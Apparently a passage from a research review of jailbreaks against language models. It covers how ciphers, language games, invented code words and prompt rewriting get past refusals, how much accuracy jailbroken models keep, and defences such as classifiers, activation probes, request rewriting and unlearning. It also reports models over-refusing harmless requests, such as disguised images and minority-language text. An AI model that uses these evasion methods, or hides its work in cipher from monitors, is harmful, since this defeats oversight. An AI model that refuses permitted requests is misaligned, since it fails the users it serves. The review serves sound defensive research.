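Souly and colleagues then tested whether jailbreaks make answers worse. They applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests for Dolphin, an open model trained to drop its refusals, and the same jailbreaks to 171 harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. Neither model had much reason to refuse, so worse answers would point to a loss of ability. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in safety-trained models tended to produce the worst answers. The researchers had the impression that unusual encodings were especially damaging.

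Judging a harmful answer properly takes expertise, and even an expert can't tell how much better the answer would have been without the jailbreak. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology questions, then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to be about topics such as bombs, and the model's existing safety training made it refuse 92.8% of them.

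They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the model's original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

The second accuracy covers only the questions the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. If accuracy falls from 94% to 47%, the tax is 50%.

The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the method. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt, reduced Llama models' accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. Filling the prompt with examples of the model answering forbidden questions reduced accuracy very little. A simple instruction that cancelled the ban didn't reduce it at all, so the losses didn't come from teaching the model to refuse. Two rewriting methods got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the reworded problems, but its accuracy fell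 by up to 26%.

A jailbreak's success rate didn't predict how much it reduced the accuracy of the model's answers, and the reduction was no smaller in larger Llama models. None of the eight methods used a cipher, though. The closest was translation into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili.

### What newer models retain

Anthropic's *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026) finds that jailbreaks, including ciphers, reduce stronger models' ability to answer questions much less than weaker models'. It tested five Claude models on five sets of science questions, mostly in biology, altered by 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers. The questions were harmless, so the experiment measured how well models answer questions altered by a jailbreak, not whether the jailbreak overcomes a refusal.

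The researchers tried ten prompting strategies for each combination of model, jailbreak and question set. One told the model to decode everything before answering, for example, and another asked it to criticise its own first answer. They kept the most accurate result, and did the same for the questions without a jailbreak. The table gives accuracy on two of the five sets and the average relative loss on all five:

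| Model | GPQA Diamond, plain | GPQA Diamond, jailbroken | WMDP biology, plain | WMDP biology, jailbroken | Average loss, all five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 82.2% | 55.1% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 85.5% | 73.8% | 24% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 86.4% | 77.8% | 19% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 88.5% | 82.4% | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 88.7% | 83.5% | 11% |
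| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking effort | 92.4% | 87.3% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 8% |

The average loss of accuracy fell from 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 at that setting did better on all five question sets than Sonnet 4.5 did on the plain questions. Most of its loss came from one set, about planning DNA cloning, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. Its average loss on the other four sets was 3.5%.

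Better decoding explains much of the improvement. The team checked transcripts from three of the models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They found a correlation of 0.793 between decoding success and accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Some of the correlation may arise because stronger models are better at both decoding and science.

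The jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on questions that needed reasoning than on questions that mainly needed recall. Without a jailbreak, reasoning before answering raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points on GPQA Diamond but only one point on WMDP biology. Averaged over the models, the jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP biology. The researchers suggest that decoding may use capacity that models need for reasoning, though they didn't test this. Losses were also larger when a jailbreak added more text, but not when the text was more improbable to a model. This fits the idea that decoding causes the losses, rather than the strangeness of the text.

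These results are hard to reconcile with Nikolić and colleagues' finding that larger models lost just as much accuracy when jailbroken. The kind of jailbreak may explain part of the difference. A cipher preserves the whole question, so a more capable model can recover it, whereas a second model rewriting the prompt may lose or confuse details that no model could restore. But this can't be the full explanation, because in some of their tests Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model to leave the question itself unchanged, and accuracy still fell.

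The figures for the newer models may also understate the loss of accuracy. The researchers chose the best of the ten strategies by checking the answer key, which a real attacker wouldn't have. They did the same for the plain questions, so this choice probably affects the relative loss less than it affects accuracy. Multiple-choice questions also understate the loss, because a model can score about 25% on four options by guessing. On GPQA Diamond, Haiku 4.5 lost 39% of its accuracy but 64% of its margin over guessing. In the two-step strategies, the model received the answer options in plain text after reasoning about the disguised question, which could help if it had decoded only part of the question.

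All the models came from one family, and the researchers had to assume that losses on harmless biology questions carry over to harmful requests. Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's safeguards, so a small loss of accuracy doesn't mean that an attacker could use the jailbreak.

Longer tasks gave a very different result in a preliminary test. The team gave biology research tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 that lacked the usual refusals and could search the web and delegate to other agents. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. Small errors may build up over many steps. For example, if a jailbreak lowered the reliability of each step from 99% to 95%, the chance of getting ten steps right would fall from about 90% to 60%.

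Much of that 40% may be due to the test setup. By default, the agent decoded its instructions once and then worked in plain text, which an outside monitor could easily detect. The researchers therefore told it to keep working in cipher, but it did so in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher. A skilled attacker might find a method that loses less, or might lose even more by keeping everything in cipher.

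### From refusal to danger

A success rate is good evidence about refusal when researchers report it with the share of refusals and a check that the model could read the disguise. Even then, it applies only to one set of requests, one judge and one number of attempts. To estimate danger, researchers also need to know how good the answers are. Suppose a model is normally right 80% of the time. One disguise gets answers to 90% of requests but halves the model's accuracy, so 36% of requests get a correct answer. Another gets answers to only 60% of requests but leaves accuracy unchanged, so 48% get a correct answer. The second disguise is more useful to an attacker, even though the first prevents more refusals.

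A correct answer is also less dangerous if the attacker could easily have found it elsewhere. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that publishing the replies would do no harm. A high score on their test shows that a model's refusals failed and that its answers were specific and convincing, but not that it gave the attacker any new ability.

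Weaker models handle ciphers poorly, which limits what an attacker can get from them. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* advises developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when they argue that a frontier model is safe. Its results support that advice for short questions, but there is still little evidence on long tasks. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to models without safety training, so that they can measure the jailbreak tax more directly, on harmful tasks with checkable results, such as those in cybersecurity.

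## Whether safeguards should sit inside or outside the model

A developer can try to stop disguised requests by changing the model or by putting checks around it. The developer can change the model by extending safety training to many more text formats and by removing dangerous knowledge from the training data. For checks around the model, the developer can rewrite each request in plain text before judging it, or run separate classifiers, which are models that label requests and replies as harmful or harmless.

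### Safety-capability parity

An outside check may not understand everything the model understands. Suppose that a small filter guards a large model, and a user sends:

> V2hlcmUgaXMgdGhlIGxpYnJhcnk/

A large model can read "Where is the library?" when it is written in Base64, but a filter that never learned Base64 can't. The filter would let through a harmful question in the same form, and if the model replied in Base64, a similar filter on replies would let through the answer too. Wei and colleagues therefore argued in 2023 for safety-capability parity, the principle that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, mostly couldn't read their Base64 requests, so it would have made a poor filter for GPT-4.

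A developer could close this gap by running a Base64 decoder ahead of the filter, but that doesn't help with a code that a user has just invented and explained in the prompt. Human reviewers may not help much either, since Wei and colleagues expect even skilled reviewers to struggle with disguised text without assistance. They also warn that more capable models may learn to hide messages inside innocent-looking text.

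Safety training has an advantage here, because the model can use everything it understands when it decides whether to refuse. But a model can understand a harmful request and still answer it, as GPT-4o did with requests written in Handa and colleagues' new code. A filter as capable as GPT-4o might make the same mistakes, and would cost about as much to run as the model it protects.

### Safety training on many formats

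Broader safety training needs no second system and adds nothing to the cost of each reply. Fine-tuning on one language game, or even seven, transferred poorly to others, but a developer could generate examples in hundreds of formats. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that this might work. The researchers trained classifiers at Anthropic on text that they had translated, paraphrased or disguised. With more kinds of transformation in the training data, the classifiers generally caught more jailbreaks at the same rate of false alarms. But a classifier only has to label text, while a chat model also has to follow instructions, so the same training may help a chat model less.

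Adding more formats also wouldn't resolve the conflict between following instructions and refusing. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers may have to build human values into pretraining instead of adding them afterwards.

The main drawback is that a model may learn to treat the format itself as a sign of harm. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) gave models harmless instructions disguised in images, and a Claude Sonnet model refused 69% of them. They suggest that this happens most with formats in which safety examples are common relative to ordinary ones. Ciphers, for example, probably make up a larger share of safety data than of pretraining data, so a model sees them mostly in connection with attacks. Adding harmless requests in the same formats should reduce the problem, but the developer then needs two sets of examples for every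 format.

### Rewriting the request first

A developer can convert each request to the format in which the model already refuses well, instead of teaching it to refuse in every format. Broomfield and colleagues start from the idea that a model that responds safely to one version of a request should respond safely to every version with the same meaning. Models at the time fell well short of this. Of the attacks that succeeded on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when the team split the text over several messages, and 8.3% worked only when it was all in one message.

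Their safeguard, the Structure Rewriting Guardrail, asks a model to turn the user's text and images into a plain English instruction without answering it. The protected model then responds to the plain version. If it refuses, the user receives that refusal. Otherwise, the model answers the original request. The team tested this on GPT-4o with the two kinds of image attack that had worked best on it:

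| System | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-4o with NeMo Guardrails | 7% | 42% |
| GPT-4o with rewriting | 6% | 17% |

NeMo Guardrails, a widely used Nvidia system in which a language model moderates the conversation, stopped about as many attacks as rewriting did but refused far more harmless requests. GPT-4o itself accounted for some of the 17%, since the rewriting check alone wrongly flagged only 6%, and most of those were mistakes by the automatic judge.

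The results are promising for disguises that a model can read reliably. They don't establish how well rewriting works on ciphers or language games, because both of the attacks tested spread the words of a request over several images. Broomfield and colleagues recommend a rewriting model at least as capable as the protected one, as safety-capability parity would require, and they used GPT-4o for both. With this defence, a harmless request takes three model responses instead of one. If the rewritten version leaves out the harmful part, the check passes it and the model answers the original request.

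SmoothLLM, a defence by Alexander Robey and colleagues, also changes the request, but without interpreting it. The system makes several copies of the prompt and alters some characters at random in each one. It sends every copy to the model, checks whether most of the replies are refusals or harmful answers, and returns a reply from the majority. The method is suited to blocking jailbreaks that add a string of odd characters found by automated search, because such a string often stops working when a few of its characters change.

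Long and colleagues tried SmoothLLM on their eight invented language games. This table averages their results over the games, with changes in percentage points:

| Model | Attack success rate with SmoothLLM | Average change | Games in which the rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44% | +10.5 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 47% | −7.1 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 47% | −5.9 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72% | −7.5 | 3 |
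| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | −2.4 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65% | −0.6 | 4 |

The rate rose in 24 of the 48 combinations of model and game and fell in the other 24. In the game that moves the last letter of each word to the front, it rose by 23 points on the smallest Qwen model and fell by 32 points on Qwen2.5 32B.

Random changes probably do little against language games because the games survive typing errors. A model that can read "brubead" as "bread" can probably also read "brubeqd". Voting doesn't help either unless the changes already make most copies fail. If each of five copies independently gets a harmful answer with probability $p$, the chance of a harmful majority is

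$$\sum_{j=3}^{5} \binom{5}{j} p^j (1-p)^{5-j}$$

This lowers a 30% chance to 16% but raises a 70% chance to 84%. Voting could therefore explain some of the increases, but it is unlikely to explain those on Qwen2.5 7B, where fewer than half of the requests in each game had succeeded initially. Long and colleagues don't explain the increases.

### Classifiers that read requests and replies

A classifier only decides whether to block, without changing the model or the request. To train theirs, Sharma and colleagues first wrote a constitution, a plain-language list of the kinds of content to permit and forbid. For chemical weapons, they permitted explanations of school chemistry and forbade help with purifying restricted chemicals. They then had a language model without safety training write requests and replies of each kind. They disguised many of these examples, then had a model invent more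 jailbreaks from descriptions of known ones.

One fine-tuned classifier reads requests and another reads replies. The second estimates after every token whether the full reply will be harmful, and can stop the model partway through. If a new danger appears, the developer can revise the constitution and train new classifiers without retraining the chat model.

Sharma and colleagues invited outside testers to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on most questions in a subject. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total, trying encodings among many other methods. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gave. But the prototype was far too strict to release, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat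 service.

A later version was much more practical. On 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used methods left out of the classifiers' training, the guarded model blocked 95%, compared with 14% for the model alone. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the computing needed by 23.7%. The team's full collection of attempts mixed ciphers with translations, rewordings and other jailbreaks, so the 95% doesn't measure resistance to encoding by itself. The team also set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many of the collected jailbreaks as possible while limiting false alarms, which may make the 95% somewhat generous.

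Checking the reply seems to avoid the problem of disguised requests, since a harmful answer is harmful whatever the request looked like. But it works only if the classifier can read the answer. A capable classifier can decode a reply in Base64 without any help. It has a harder time if the user has told the model to call flour "sand" and a loaf "a brick". The reply might then read:

> Mix the sand with water and bake the brick for forty minutes.

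No classifier could tell for certain from this sentence alone that it is about bread. Sharma and colleagues anticipated the problem and trained the request classifier to block attempts to set up such codes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers still found ways around the pair of classifiers. It replaces the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request and so can identify what "sand" stands for.

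This made the system use more compute, because a larger model now had to read every reply. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute in two steps. First, they put a small classifier in front of the large one and sent on only the suspicious exchanges. Many false alarms from the small classifier were acceptable, because each one led to a second check instead of a refusal.

Then they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's own activations. If $h_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, the probe estimates the chance of harm as

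$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b)$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ again gives a value between 0 and 1. The model has already computed $h_t$ in order to write its reply, so the probe costs almost nothing. For a 27-billion-parameter model, it would take about 377,000 operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. To keep one odd token from triggering an alarm, the system averages the scores over recent tokens. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier and combined the two scores for the final decision.

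The table compares the four systems. Testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions, and a jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five:

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
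| Small classifier, then a large one | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a large classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system saves a lot of computation, but its gain in security is less certain. If it had been no safer than the first system, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and payments changed during the work. Little of the fall in refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues report, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% in the final system, came from the new design, because their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports that some attacks still get past deployed classifiers, though most of those it tested do not.

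The probe is partly an inside safeguard and partly an outside one. A developer trains it separately and it can't change the model's reply, but it can use whatever the model has computed about a disguised request. The errors of the probe and a separate classifier also overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, so combining the probe with a classifier caught more attacks. The probe may be less reliable when program code hides the request, since the harmfulness signals that Chua and colleagues measured were weak in that case. A probe trained on disguised requests might do better.

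### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer could also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. If a model never learned how to make a certain poison, it can't explain the method in English, Base64 or Ubbi Dubbi. This is the only one of the four approaches that doesn't depend on recognising a disguised request when it arrives.

Filtering has to be thorough, however, and it has to happen before or during training, when there is an enormous amount of text to check. At the scale of Olmo 3's pretraining data, a filter that wrongly removed one document in a thousand would discard nearly four million documents, many of them probably about medicine, chemistry or computer security. A capable model might still infer the missing information from the remaining documents, and a model with web search could look it up.

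Developers can instead try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. The format problem can return here, because training a model not to answer in English may leave the knowledge available in other forms. Long and colleagues cite researchers who argue that unlearning should therefore be independent of form.

Removing knowledge also does nothing about requests that need no special knowledge. Any model that can write a polite letter has most of what it needs to write a threatening one. Tests such as Yuan and colleagues', which cover insults and privacy violations, contain many such requests. Removal therefore works best for a few subjects in which specialised information is the main danger.

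### Limits on filtering by meaning

Even very capable filters have theoretical limits. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) considered a filter that sees only the model's reply and tries to block harmful meanings. They assumed that the model can apply any reversible rule to its reply and that the filter doesn't know which rule the user has chosen.

A simple version of their proof starts with a permitted reply $a$, such as "The bread is ready", and a forbidden reply $b$. Some reversible rule $g$ swaps them:

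$$g(b) = a \qquad g^{-1}(a) = b$$

If the model applies the rule, a user who knows the rule can read "The bread is ready" as the forbidden reply. The filter can't exclude this possibility, so it must block "The bread is ready" as well. The same argument applies to every other permitted reply, so a filter that blocks all harmful meanings would have to block every reply.

The proof shows that perfect filtering is impossible under these assumptions, but it is a poor guide to how often filters fail. To set up that exact swap, a user would already need to know the forbidden reply. Practical codes have to work on text the user hasn't seen, usually letter by letter or word by word, and they tend to leave traces. Glukhov and colleagues also concede that the strict result doesn't apply to a filter that reads the request and reply together, because the user normally has to explain the code somewhere.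 The exchange classifier is such a filter. Glukhov and colleagues also didn't consider safeguards that use a model's internal activations.

A filter that reads both prompts and responses still has limits. A user can ask for harmless-looking pieces in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. Also, no general method can determine what every program will do from its text. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security, controlling who has access to what and monitoring use.

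Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a limit on filters that read requests and do less computing than the model. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to open. In one design, opening the puzzle requires squaring a number repeatedly, with each step depending on the one before. If a harmful instruction is inside a puzzle that takes a million steps to open, a model that can take that many steps can read it, but a filter limited to a thousand can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

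This is much like safety-capability parity, except that the filter lacks computing time instead of knowledge. The proof shows only that such a model could exist, and the model it describes is specially built. Ball and colleagues argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, and conclude that filters without access to a model's internals can't guarantee safety. This result doesn't seem to apply to a probe, which reads the model's activations after the puzzle has been solved.

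Safeguards inside the model have a similar limit. Wolf and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that if training makes a behaviour rarer without eliminating it, some prompt can still bring it out. Neither location offers a guarantee, so the practical case for using both depends on how much each one adds. Sharma and colleagues measured this on a sample of prompts from their testers. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the request classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding the reply classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Testers had reworded the questions to get past the classifiers, which probably explains the low starting rates, so the sample may understate how much safety training helps against plainer requests.

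### Blocking text that a filter cannot read

A cautious developer might block anything the filter can't read. This would stop many disguised requests, but it would also affect people who aren't disguising anything. Programmers paste in Base64 when they work with email attachments, images in web pages or data from other programs, and much other code and data also looks unlike ordinary prose. Blocking unfamiliar text would make the model less useful for work where such text is normal.

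Safeguards that rewrite or block unfamiliar text would also heavily burden speakers of minority languages. In the web collection that Broomfield and colleagues examined, 43% of the text was in English, 0.047% in Tamil and 0.012% in Welsh. Models properly understood only 45% of the researchers' written instructions in Tamil and Welsh. A safeguard that rewrote requests in these languages into English would often misrepresent them, and one that blocked whatever it couldn't confidently read would block many Tamil and Welsh speakers.

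Overall refusal rates can hide this. Suppose one message in a thousand is in a particular language and a safeguard wrongly refuses a fifth of those messages. The overall refusal rate rises by only 0.02 percentage points. False refusals can also be more common on some subjects. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' false refusals rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry than on general traffic.

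Developers can limit false refusals by blocking narrow kinds of content instead of unfamiliar formats. Anthropic's classifiers mostly do this by looking for help with certain weapons, though the request classifier also blocks some attempts to set up a secret code. To find out which users are wrongly refused, developers would need to report false refusals separately for computer code, encoded data and individual languages, using harmless requests that people really make in each category.
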